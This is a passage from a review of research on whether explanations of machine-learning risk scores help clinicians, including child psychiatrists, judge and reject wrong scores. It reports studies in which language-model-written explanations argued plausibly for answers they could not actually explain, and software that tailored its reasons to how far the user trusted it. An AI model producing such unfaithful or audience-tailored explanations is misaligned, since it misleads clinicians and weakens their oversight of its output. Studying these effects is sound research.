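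Psychiatrists also care about where advice comes from. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* found that psychiatrists who mainly treated adults preferred summaries of clinical notes and treatment recommendations for depression when these were described as coming from a human. An explanation may therefore have to overcome some reluctance that psychiatrists feel before they read it.

### Three kinds of explanation compared

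A more direct test of explanations comes from American hospitals and concerns adults with physical illnesses. For the preprint *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 nurses and doctors from two university health systems. Their model estimates the risk that a patient on an ordinary ward will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

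Each participant worked through five synthetic cases made by altering real records. For each case, they learned that the model rated the patient as high-risk, looked at a table of measurements such as heart rate, and chose the five they thought most important. They then saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule, one at a time and in random order. After each one, they could change their ranking. They also rated from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree) whether the explanation had increased their trust in the model's predictions.

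| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust, rated case by case | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased trust, rated at the end | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Changes to the ranking after each explanation | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Inputs or conditions shown, on average | 5.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

In the individual cases, the average rating for attribution fell about halfway between neutral and "I agree somewhat" (a rating of 1). Attribution's lead was statistically significant in those ratings, but its lead in the ratings at the end could have been due to chance. Brown and colleagues recommend attribution as the main format, with the other two as supplements.

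The last row of the table suggests that clinicians may also have favored the attribution display for its extra detail. It usually contained more information because the researchers added any input that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule for the same patient. However, 30 of the 39 said they would rather see only the few most important inputs than all of them.

A more serious weakness is that nobody rated a score shown without an explanation. Participants had to judge for themselves whether an explanation had changed their trust, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that such self-reports may not match objective measures. A more convincing study would have shown half the clinicians the score alone and the other half the score with an explanation, then asked both groups how much they trusted it.

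A doctor on the research team had also checked that all five patients looked as ill as the model rated them, so more trust was reasonable in every case. A nurse who believed any explanation she was shown could have given the same ratings as one who compared each explanation with the patient's measurements.

The changes in ranking are more interesting because they record what clinicians did. After receiving an explanation, participants sometimes changed their minds about which measurements mattered. Brown and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations can work as a second opinion. That may be right, but they did not test whether the new rankings were better than the old ones, and they warn that explanations can lead to worse decisions when the prediction is wrong.

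Doctors rated explanations as more important after using them than before, while nurses' views did not change. The researchers suspect that nurses have less use for explanations because their work follows protocols more closely. If the same is true in mental health care, an explanation that a child psychiatrist values might not help the nurse who manages the waiting list.

### Child psychiatrists and youth mental health staff

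Neiders, Kalēja and Mileiko (Global Bioethics, 2026) surveyed members of the European Society for Child and Adolescent Psychiatry about tools that predict severe mental disorders. Of the 81 who replied, 74.1% were concerned about a lack of explainability, and the same share were concerned about privacy. But 81.5% also expected the tools to allow earlier intervention.

A psychiatrist may worry about unexplained scores and still not be reassured by an explanation. The most common worry in the survey was discrimination (92.6%), and the bars for a single score can't rule that out, as the example of the boy in foster care showed.

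Other researchers have shown prototypes to people who work with young clients. McKenna, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Weighing Costs and Benefits of Delay*, used social media and referrals to recruit 57 Australian mental health professionals who had worked with people aged 12 to 30. Participants first answered a survey about AI in general. More than 80% rated transparency and clear estimates of uncertainty as important, and more than 90% said the same of an established evidence base. Suicide risk assessment is one of the main uses of risk scores, but 42% thought AI was unimportant or only slightly important for improving it.

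Fifteen of them then saw two prototypes in an interview. The first gives the probability that a young person belongs to each of three groups: early and mild symptoms, moderate symptoms with impairment, or high and complex needs. In the example, the probability was split between the lowest and highest groups, with zero for the middle one. Several participants thought this was an error.

The groups may not form a scale from mild to severe. The researchers derived them from patterns in the data of 1,284 young people, and such patterns need not fall in order of severity. The middle group, for example, has established depressive symptoms. A young man with little sign of depression but some odd experiences might fit the mild group or, if those experiences are early psychosis, the complex one, without resembling the middle group. Participants who expected a scale had good reason to be puzzled. A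 list of the answers that had raised or lowered the young man's probabilities would probably not have helped them much, because they first needed to know what the groups were.

The second prototype shows a pie chart of the chances that a client's everyday functioning will improve, stay the same or get worse over three months. Participants found it easier to understand straight away than the first. This doesn't prove that pie charts are better, because the two tools predict different things and nobody checked whether participants read the chart correctly. Although participants found the display clear, they were highly sceptical that software could predict progress in treatment, which they saw as too variable.

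Almost all interviewees wanted more detail, including the individual answers behind a rating, the quality of the questionnaires and the population the model was based on. Only the individual answers would explain a particular score. Most said they would follow their own judgement if they disagreed with the software, but three clinical supervisors wanted to use such disagreements to help less experienced colleagues notice their own biases.

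*Mental health professionals' perspectives on dynamic learning of individual-level trajectories* describes a similar study, which used interviews and usability tests with 21 professionals in Australia, Canada and the United States to assess a tool that forecasts how a young client's suicidal thoughts will change over time. These professionals were also willing to use predictions, but only as an aid to their own decisions, and they asked for more transparency about the model and clear guidelines for its use.

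In *Adolescent, parent, and provider attitudes toward a machine learning based clinical decision support system*, eight clinicians in focus groups saw a prototype of software that helps choose a treatment for a depressed adolescent. Clinicians then used it in appointments with six adolescent patients and their parents. They found it useful and easy to understand, but the study included no appointments without it for comparison.

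Of these projects, Norway's IDDEAS (Individualized Digital Decision Assist System) comes closest to a controlled test in child psychiatry. It compares a child's information with diagnostic guidelines, starting with those for ADHD, but at this stage does not give a risk score. In *Usability of the IDDEAS prototype in child and adolescent mental health services* (2023), 14 psychologists and six psychiatrists from ten clinics each assessed four invented patients, two with the prototype and two without, in random order.

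In short interviews afterwards, all 20 participants liked seeing the patient's information beside the guidelines. Three thought the step-by-step guidance could help beginners. One wanted the software to show which symptoms were missing when a patient did not meet the criteria for ADHD, "so that I can think critically about it". This request is close to one for a counterfactual explanation, which the participant wanted in order to check their own assessment rather than to decide whether to trust the software.

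The full IDDEAS study won't settle the question of trust either. According to its entry in the ISRCTN registry of clinical studies, *Testing an individualised digital decision assist system for the diagnosis and management* (2020), the researchers planned to recruit 30 clinicians. The main outcome is the accuracy of their diagnoses and treatment plans with and without the system. Clinicians also rate the system's usability and relevance, but the entry doesn't list trust as an outcome. The study was due to end in December 2023. The entry, last edited in March 2022, lists an abstract with results but no full results paper.

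To test how explanations affect trust, researchers would have to give child psychiatrists the same scores with and without an explanation. None of these studies of child and youth services did this, though such a trial may exist.

### Displays that clinicians can check against the patient

Clinicians at a Norwegian hospital came to accept a model with almost no explanation of how it worked. For *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) spent 18 months following the team that developed the model. It estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. The task is not psychiatric, but as in psychiatry, specialists forecast a child's diagnosis from behaviour, using trained judgement that they find hard to put into words.

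The developers assumed that the clinicians would want a technical explanation, such as one from SHAP. When asked what they needed, the clinicians couldn't say, so the team showed them bare scores and waited for questions. The first infant had a score of 1%. The clinicians agreed with it and asked nothing. The second infant also had a score of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried about the child, and one asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

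The developers then watched three clinicians disagree about an infant. The one who saw signs of cerebral palsy replayed ten seconds of the video until the other two saw them too. This gave the team the idea for a graph of the model's risk estimate for each five-second stretch of video. The third infant's overall score was 8%, and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence without other signs.

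The eighth infant was a harder test because the score was 76% but the clinicians thought the risk was low. When one clinician looked at the graph, her first thought was "What did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a standard assessment of the infant's movements, on which the infant did not do very well. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the infant more closely.

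The developers considered this a success because the clinicians had taken the score seriously without simply giving in to it. That seems a fair description of how they behaved, but it doesn't show that they were right to trust the model. Clinicians can usually diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence only when a child is between one and two, so nobody could know whether the score was too high when they discussed it. The study also involved only three clinicians and nine infants, and the team revealed each score only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment.

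The graph shows clinicians where to look, but not why the model reacted to a clenched fist, or even whether it did. Clinicians then judge the infant's movements for themselves. A score based on a recorded interview could work similarly, because a psychiatrist can listen again to the part that raised the score. She can check much less of a score based on eight years of medical records. She can read that a doctor recorded a sleep problem when the child was three, but she can no longer examine the child at that age.

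Psychologists at a Danish online clinic for adults also compared a model's output with their own reading of each case. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine people on the clinic's screening team while they tried the software on four invented patients. The model uses questionnaires to suggest treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia, rather than to forecast illness.

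The software runs each patient's answers through the model 100 times, switching off a random 5% of the network each time. It then draws the resulting probabilities for each treatment as a violin plot, a shape that is widest where most of the results fall. The more stretched the shape, the more the probabilities varied between runs. Below the plots, bars show which answers counted for and against the suggested treatment.

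The psychologists mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", which the researchers had defined for them, but they read the plots correctly and said they would look mainly at the plots in daily work. One psychologist would have the team review a patient if the shapes for two treatments overlapped a lot. This is a sensible use of the plots, but a compact shape can be misleading because all 100 runs come from one trained model. If that model has learned something false about a group of patients, the runs may all be wrong in the same way.

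The bars were especially useful for one patient, whose questionnaire totals were all low and whom several psychologists found hard to assess. They showed that the model was relying mainly on his statement that he had a phobia, which some of the psychologists had overlooked. For a clinician in a hurry, the most practical benefit of a feature attribution is probably that it can direct her to an entry she has missed, which she can then judge without having to trust the model.

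The psychologists would trust the software to send straightforward cases on to an interview, but not to reject anyone or make a diagnosis. They were also uneasy that it ignored what patients had written in their own words, which might include something that changed the whole assessment. They needed to know that it would not overlook a patient at high risk of suicide.

### Alerts in intensive care

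Some clinicians care less about explanations than about whether the software is right. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 Australian doctors and nurses, four from children's intensive care and one from neonatal care. The software in the study warns staff up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs would trigger an alarm.

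The researchers showed the clinicians two patients whose deterioration the model had correctly predicted, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the main factor from the first method was the vital sign that later set off the alarm, while none of the factors from the second method matched it. This kind of disagreement troubled many of the data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, but the clinicians were mostly unconcerned. They would examine the patient anyway, and six of them said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

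Their attitude makes sense for an alert, which mainly brings a nurse to the bedside, where she can see for herself what is wrong. A psychiatrist using a list of reasons to choose between family therapy and medication would have more cause to worry if another method gave a different list. The researchers had also deliberately chosen correct predictions, so nobody knows how relaxed the clinicians would have been about conflicting explanations of a false alarm.

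Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most while a tool is new, and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. This is plausible, but the researchers did not observe this change, because the clinicians were only predicting how their own trust would develop. Each gave one interview of about an hour, using a prototype, and none had worked with AI-based decision support.

### Trust that follows agreement

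Clinicians in several of these studies trusted software more when its output matched their own judgement. Twelve of the 14 intensive care clinicians made this link. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools in Health Care* reports the same tendency among clinicians and caregivers. One of the Danish psychologists said that agreeing with the model on a few cases had increased their trust in it, but added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well".

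A psychologist who is usually right can reasonably trust a model that agrees with her, because it is probably right quite often too. But agreement is a poor way to choose between models. Suppose the psychologists at a clinic choose the right treatment for 70 of every 100 patients. Model A copies them exactly, including their mistakes, so it is also right for 70. Model B is right for 60 of the 70 patients they got right and 20 of the 30 they got wrong, which makes 80 in total. The psychologists would never disagree with Model A, but they would disagree with Model B about at least 30 patients. If they judged by agreement, they would prefer A, even though B would choose the right treatment for more patients.

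The Danish model is similar to Model A in that it learned from the treatments the clinic's own psychologists had chosen. Kelly and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.79, which means that the model matched those choices 79% of the time, averaged over the four treatments. The psychologists who tried it were therefore bound to agree with it often. Their agreement is evidence that the model had learned to screen patients as they do, but not that the patients got better.

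An explanation can add to this effect. If the bar chart lists poor sleep and earlier self-harm, the score seems more reliable to a psychiatrist who would have cited the same reasons, even though those reasons would look just as familiar beside a score that was far too high.

A systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, cited by Kelly and colleagues, found that explanations sometimes had no effect on clinicians' trust and sometimes lowered it, for instance when they were confusing or took too much effort to read. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies of AI tools in general, counts 28 that reported more trust, confidence or willingness to use the software. Only 11 documented a favourable change in what clinicians did. This gap suggests that the case for these tools often depends on what clinicians say about them. It doesn't show that trust had no effect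 on behaviour, because some of the other studies may not have looked for a change.

Clinicians have not clearly preferred one explanation format across studies. Hospital clinicians favoured attribution over counterfactuals and rules, whereas the experts who rated CHiRPE ranked a bar plot of single words last and preferred text. The Danish psychologists relied on violin plots, and the Norwegian clinicians on a graph of the video. Each group chose from different formats, or had only one, so these preferences can't be combined into a ranking. Clinicians seem to want short explanations. Half of the intensive care clinicians asked for explanations that were simple, concise and optional.

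Letting clinicians find out how often the software is right may be the most reliable way to earn their trust. Eleven of the 14 intensive-care clinicians said their trust would depend on repeated use and on how accurate the predictions proved. They would learn within hours whether an alert was correct. A paediatrician who uses a model like Duke's on a five-year-old may have to wait four years, and by then the child may have a different doctor. She would therefore need to see results from tests on similar children before she started. The Danish psychologists saw no such results for their model, and some said they would want evidence of its validity before relying on it.

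## Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong scores

Even a good model that clinicians trust will produce some wrong scores. The main safety argument for explanations is that they help clinicians notice these scores. Researchers can test this only if they know which scores are wrong, which is easiest when the software gives a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a child needs an urgent assessment.

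Suppose the software is right about 80 of 100 children and wrong about 20. For each child, a clinician either follows its answer or does the opposite.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she follows | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers she follows | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 60 + 12 = 72 | 72 + 4 = 76 |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 80% |

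The explanations doubled her over-reliance, but they would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy, because she makes four more correct decisions with them. Without explanations, she followed 75% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With them, she follows 90% and 80%, so the gap has shrunk from 35 percentage points to 10. She has become more willing to follow the software and worse at judging when to. She would have made 80 correct decisions by following it every time.

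Whether the explanations help overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. They prevent 12 mistakes in which the clinician rejects a right answer and cause 8 in which she follows a wrong one. If following a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the explanations do more harm than good when 8k > 12, which means k > 1.5.

If all 100 answers concern adolescents whom the software rates as safe to wait, following a wrong answer may leave a suicidal adolescent unseen for weeks, while rejecting a right one gives someone an appointment sooner than necessary. The first mistake is surely more than 1.5 times as bad, so the trade is unacceptable. If the software only recommends a short phone call from a nurse, the trade is a good one, because following a wrong answer wastes ten minutes, while rejecting a right one may leave a child without help.

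The trade-off may also be unacceptable if most of the wrong scores concern one group, such as adolescents in foster care. The clinician's judgement may be these adolescents' only protection against the model's errors, and they would be subject to most of the extra mistakes while other children benefited.

### Deliberately wrong advice about depression

In an early psychiatric experiment, *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested wrong advice about antidepressants. They asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose drugs for invented adults with depression. Each clinician made five choices without advice and 12 with a recommendation that seemed to come from a machine learning model but that the researchers had made up. Four of the 12 recommendations were wrong. One of these was venlafaxine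 for a patient whose heart disease made it a poor choice. The screen also listed other, reasonable drugs, so a clinician who noticed the problem could easily choose one.

Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as 0 (worst), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). A clinician's accuracy is the average rating of the drugs she chose. Without advice, accuracy averaged 0.357.

| Explanation | Accuracy after correct advice | Accuracy after wrong advice |
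|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Experts' rules of thumb for prescribing | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians' accuracy was 0.357 without advice and fell to an average of 0.299 when the advice was wrong. None of the explanations brought it back to 0.357, which is good evidence that they failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice. Accuracy was lowest with the four facts, which resemble a simple feature attribution, and this was the only condition significantly worse than no advice. But the difference between 0.262 with the four facts and 0.298 with no explanation could be chance, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the four facts made things worse.

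The clinicians also ignored most of the good advice. Anyone who followed every correct recommendation would have scored 1 in those cases, but the average was 0.384, hardly better than with no advice. Under-reliance was at least as big a problem as over-reliance. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how reliable the software was, which may have made them wary.

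The clinicians' self-reports poorly reflected their choices. Their confidence averaged 3.67 out of 5 without advice and 3.62 after wrong advice, although their choices were worse after wrong advice. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% among those who were not familiar with it at all. Yet clinicians more familiar with machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more useful.

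The Canadian experiment in which psychiatrists preferred advice they believed came from a human also included deliberate errors. The 83 participants, mostly trainees, read notes on four visits by an invented woman with depression, along with a summary of each note and a treatment recommendation. One wrong recommendation was to lower the dose of a drug that was helping her. On a five-point scale, participants rated correct recommendations 3.37 on average and wrong ones 1.80, so they noticed the difference. They rated correct recommendations lower when they thought the advice came from AI (3.13) than when they thought it came from a psychiatrist (3.61), but the supposed source made little difference to their ratings of wrong ones.

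Bad summaries were harder to spot. They averaged 2.95 and good ones 3.60, even though participants could check them against the full note. One bad summary left out the drug's side effects, and a missing fact is less noticeable than a strange suggestion.

These ratings are encouraging, but participants did not have to choose a treatment. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment also rated wrong recommendations as less helpful than correct ones, but they still chose worse drugs after seeing the wrong ones. The Canadian recommendations came without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether reasons would have helped.

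### A biased model with its bias on display

Amann and colleagues expected explanations to be most useful against systematic errors. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a large test of this in general medicine, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. The test involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The clinicians judged whether hospital patients with respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

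The trade publication McKnight's Senior Living reports that each clinician assessed two patients without software, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map, which marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

Without software, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps, to about 77%. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%, and the heat maps did not help clinicians recover from this drop.

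Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in patients who didn't have it, even though the heat maps showed signs of the model's fault. The maps marked features such as bone density, which reflects the patient's age, when the clinician was looking for lung disease. This failure is more troubling than the one involving the boy in foster care, because the bars in his case showed no sign of the model's fault.

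According to Jabbour, the problem is that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the model, but clinicians must work out for themselves that a bright collarbone means the model is using the patient's age. A bar labelled "age" would have made this more obvious. Feature attributions for a child's risk score might therefore expose this kind of bias somewhat better than heat maps, if the biased input appears among the bars.

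Other medical studies have found that explanations add little benefit beyond the software's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% accurate with the software's prediction and 88.5% accurate with both the prediction and an explanation, but the last increase could have been due to chance.

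In *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), participants made 51% of referral decisions correctly on their own and did better with AI. Neither of two kinds of explanation made a significant difference. One came from a scorecard, much like the points table Rudin would prefer to a black box, so the study comes close to testing her proposal. But the software gave each group only one wrong recommendation in five patients, too few to show much about over-reliance.

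Some studies include no wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, all the diagnostic advice was correct, as the researchers acknowledge, so a participant who always agreed with it would have appeared to be an ideal user.

### Forecasting recovery from psychosis

More recent work comes closer to a risk score. Van Dee, Kia and colleagues (2025), in *Prognostic predictions in psychosis*, gave 12 psychiatrists and 12 trainees written information about adults with a first episode of psychosis. All 66 patients had been in a drug trial, so the researchers knew their outcomes. For each of 22 patients, each participant estimated, as a percentage, the chance that the patient's symptoms would be in remission after ten weeks and the chance that the patient would by then be functioning with only mild difficulties.

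Participants then saw a model's forecast, based on the same information and labelled "uncertain", "certain" or "definite". The software gave no reasons. Participants could then change their own estimates.

| Accuracy | Participants before seeing the forecast | Participants afterwards | Model alone | Average of participant and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remission of symptoms | 52% | 51% | 50% | 54% |
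| Good functioning | 72% | 72% | 79% | 79% |

Participants changed about a quarter of their estimates, with individuals ranging from none to 77%. About as many changes went in the wrong direction as in the right one, so the forecasts influenced the participants without making them more accurate. The certainty labels evidently weren't enough for them to tell when to rely on the model.

When predicting symptoms, participants seem to have adopted the model's optimistic bias. The model predicted remission for 76% of the patients who did not reach it. After seeing its forecasts, participants correctly identified more of the patients who reached remission (71%, up from 65%) but fewer of those who didn't (38%, down from 44%).

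The model's lead on functioning is weak evidence that its predictions were useful. The published figures imply that only eight of the 66 patients reached this outcome, so answering "no" for every patient would have been right 88% of the time. If the model's predictions contained little useful information, no display could have helped participants much.

van Dee and colleagues see more promise in hard cases, where at most three of the eight participants had made a correct prediction. The model did better than the participants in these cases, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). This comparison favours the model, because the researchers picked the cases in which most participants had been wrong. A coin toss would also have beaten them there. The researchers could find no feature that would let a psychiatrist recognise a hard case in advance.

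The researchers suggest averaging the two forecasts every time, so the psychiatrist doesn't have to decide when to rely on the model. In their study, averaging would have predicted symptoms slightly more accurately than either forecast alone. They also call for better explanations, but the study can't show whether those would have worked.

### Why clinicians follow wrong answers

A well-written explanation can be convincing whether or not the answer is right. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) showed this with doctors who diagnosed synthetic patients, each with four possible conditions. The "AI assistant" was a simulation that gave right or wrong answers at random, at rates the researchers had set. A language model then wrote three or four sentences supporting whichever answer the simulation gave. These explanations offered a plausible medical argument but could not describe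 how the assistant had reached its answer, because it had done no reasoning. Doctors who saw these explanations with every diagnosis made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw only the answer and a confidence figure.

The narratives that experts liked in CHiRPE are similar, because a language model also writes them after the classifier has run. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that explanations which read well but don't match the model may give people unjustified confidence in its output.

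Shorter explanations may also be more convincing. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that the four facts did badly because they gave limited, easily understood information. They cite research in which people judged an explanation more probable when it named fewer causes.

Checking an AI system's reasoning takes effort, and an explanation can make that effort seem unnecessary. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 members of the public took part in a fact-checking experiment in which they could open the documents behind an AI system's verdict. They used the documents less when the system also gave a written explanation, although they went back to them when the explanation seemed poor. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents. A psychiatrist has more at stake than someone checking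 a news claim, which may encourage her to check, but she also has more to read, which may discourage her.

Time pressure and fatigue probably make this worse. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that adding an explanation did not significantly increase how closely participants followed the AI's suggestion. The researchers suggest that, because the long series of decisions was tiring, participants may have settled early on a rule of thumb about whether to use the explanations. Half of the intensive care clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed hoped that explanations would help when they were overloaded, but that is when they would have the least time to check them. None of these studies compared rushed clinicians with unhurried ones, so the effect of time pressure is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

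A clinician's first impression can mislead her too. Half of the clinicians in the same interviews wanted explanations that fitted their understanding of the patient, and a neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth". This works well if the first impression is right. But suppose a paediatrician sees a boy who sits quietly through his appointment, and a model gives him a low ADHD score because his teachers have reported no problems. The explanation matches what she saw, so she has no reason to look further, even if the boy has ADHD. Amann and colleagues concede that random errors will probably go unnoticed when the doctor and the software agree.

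Experiments can easily miss errors that the doctor and the software share. Srinivasan and Thomason counted over-reliance only when a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the software's, because people who already agree with the software rarely change their minds. They therefore excluded cases where both diagnoses were wrong in the same way from the start, although such a mistake would harm a real patient just as much.

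### Deciding first and showing uncertainty

One proposed remedy is to make clinicians commit to a judgement before they see the score. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. It appeals because a psychiatrist who has written down "low risk" has to give herself a reason to change it.

Deciding before seeing the software's answer does not fully prevent over-reliance. Participants in the psychosis study made their own forecast first, but still moved in the wrong direction as often as in the right one. The doctors in *Adjust for Trust* also gave their own diagnosis first, but still switched to some wrong diagnoses. Neither study included a group that saw the software's answer straight away, so deciding first may still have reduced over-reliance.

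Recording the first judgement also lets a hospital see how often a score changes its clinicians' minds. But a clinic can't take this step when a model ranks the waiting list, because nobody has met the child yet.

A forced pause is a simpler way to slow people down. Srinivasan and Thomason made some participants wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer whenever they had just reported high trust in it, and over-reliance fell. But the participants were members of the public answering school science questions, and ten seconds is too short to check a child's medical history.

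Showing uncertainty has had mixed results. The certainty labels in the psychosis study did not help participants choose when to rely on the model. The simulated assistant showed doctors a percentage confidence that matched how often it was right, but some doctors still accepted wrong diagnoses. A clinician may see from a percentage that she should be careful, but not know what to check.

An explanation of the uncertainty could fill this gap. Warren and colleagues tested written explanations of why an AI's output was uncertain, such as a conflict between two documents. Whichever explanation they saw, participants still considered the documents themselves most useful. In child psychiatry, the software might show a clinician that its ADHD score is uncertain because the parent reported severe problems and the teacher reported none, giving her a reason to telephone the teacher. Nobody seems to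 have tested such a display with child psychiatrists.

### Reasons against the score

Most explanations support the software's answer, so a clinician who wants to reject it has to find the reasons against it herself. An approach called evaluative AI would give the clinician the evidence for and against each possible outcome and make no recommendation. For the 14-year-old girl with a score of 20%, the display might list her earlier self-harm and poor sleep as evidence of higher risk and her supportive parents as evidence of lower risk, and leave the conclusion to the psychiatrist.

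The rules of thumb in the antidepressant experiment were a little like this, because they included reasons to avoid a drug as well as reasons to choose it. Accuracy after wrong advice was highest with these rules, at 0.327, but the differences between the explanations were too small to rule out chance.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested a less radical version. Their assistant still gave a diagnosis, but with one or two reasons it might be wrong, such as another illness that would fit the symptoms. They also varied when the assistant gave these reasons, depending on how much the user trusted it.

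Each doctor worked through 30 cases. After every case, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10. Trust strongly predicted how they responded to the assistant's next diagnosis. When trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses that differed from their own, compared with 40% otherwise.

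The researchers therefore had the assistant give reasons against its own answer when trust was above 8 and reasons for it when trust was below 5. They tested this with doctors and with members of the public answering science questions. When trust was high, the opposing reasons reduced over-reliance by 10–23%, depending on the task, without an equal rise in under-reliance. When trust was low, the supporting reasons reduced under-reliance by 13–31%. Both kinds of reason generally helped less when the assistant showed them every time.

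In a final test, members of the public answered the science questions with help from a real language model. When their trust was high, over-reliance was 56% with the ordinary version and 42% with the version that adapted to trust. When their trust was low, under-reliance was 65% with the ordinary version and 44% with the adaptive one.

This is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies, though it comes from one pair of researchers and only 20 doctors in each group, all recruited online. The method would also be hard to use in child psychiatry. Participants learned the right answer within seconds, which is impossible with a four-year forecast. It also depends on gauging how much the clinician trusts the software. When the researchers tried to estimate trust from participants' earlier interactions, their best estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the trust participants reported.

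High trust is sometimes justified. These doctors had good reason to doubt the simulated assistant, which was right 71% of the time, because they were right 74% of the time without it. But if a model were much more accurate than the clinicians, arguing against it whenever they trusted it could make them reject correct scores. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the system's reliability in future.

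Adapting explanations also raises a question of honesty. Two psychiatrists could see different reasons for the same child's score because one had trusted the software more that morning. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the software is modelling their trust. A hospital would also need to store the version each psychiatrist saw, in case a family later complained. Always showing the strongest reason on each side would avoid the problem, but the experiments suggest clinicians may pay less attention to that format.

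### Whether reliance is the right thing to measure

Some researchers think experiments like these judge clinicians too harshly. In a position paper, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, make four criticisms of studies that measure trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the software's own task:

1. They count a clinician as accepting or rejecting advice, when she may take only part of it.
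2. They present the software as a second opinion, although a hospital may use it as an alert or to sort a waiting list.
3. They test one decision, which may be a small part of her work with the patient.
4. They overlook other benefits, such as an explanation that helps her talk to a patient or justify a decision to colleagues.

The antidepressant experiment is among the studies they criticise. They argue that wrong advice may look harmful in an experiment, but in a real hospital it may lead a clinician to order a test or arrange an early follow-up, which could help the patient.

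This argument is convincing when a wrong score is too high. Suppose a model greatly overstates a girl's risk of suicide. Her psychiatrist raises her own estimate a little, asks about pills at home and books another appointment for the following week. An experiment might count this as over-reliance, but the girl has received careful treatment. The Norwegian clinicians who monitored an infant more closely after a surprisingly high score responded similarly.

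The criticism is weaker when a wrong score is too low. A falsely reassuring score gives the psychiatrist no reason to ask another question or book an early appointment, so the rest of her work is less likely to correct the mistake. The criticism also doesn't support the claim that explanations help clinicians reject wrong scores. If their value lies in conversations with families, researchers should test them there.

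Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to keep measuring reliance, but in more realistic experiments that also record what clinicians do next and whether it helps the patient. For a risk score, this could mean recording how far a psychiatrist's estimate moves towards the score, as the psychosis study did, and then whether she changes the child's appointments, treatment or safety plan.

### What an experiment in child psychiatry would need

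No experiment seems to have tested whether explanations help child psychiatrists reject wrong risk scores. The psychiatric studies all dealt with adults, and the Canadian researchers excluded four volunteers for mainly treating young people. Norway's IDDEAS study comes closest, but it does not compare decisions with and without explanations.

Results from adults may not apply to children. Child psychiatrists often have reports from parents and teachers to compare with a score, which could make errors easier to spot. But children's symptoms are less stable and the outcome may be years away, so psychiatrists may be less sure that a score is wrong.

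Researchers could run such an experiment by starting with a well-tested model and introducing errors on purpose. In some cases they might insert a false entry in the patient's record, such as a kitchen accident recorded as self-harm. In others they might instead alter the model so that it doubled the risk score for children in foster care. They should keep the results for the two kinds of error separate, because an explanation can expose a false entry far more easily than a faulty model.

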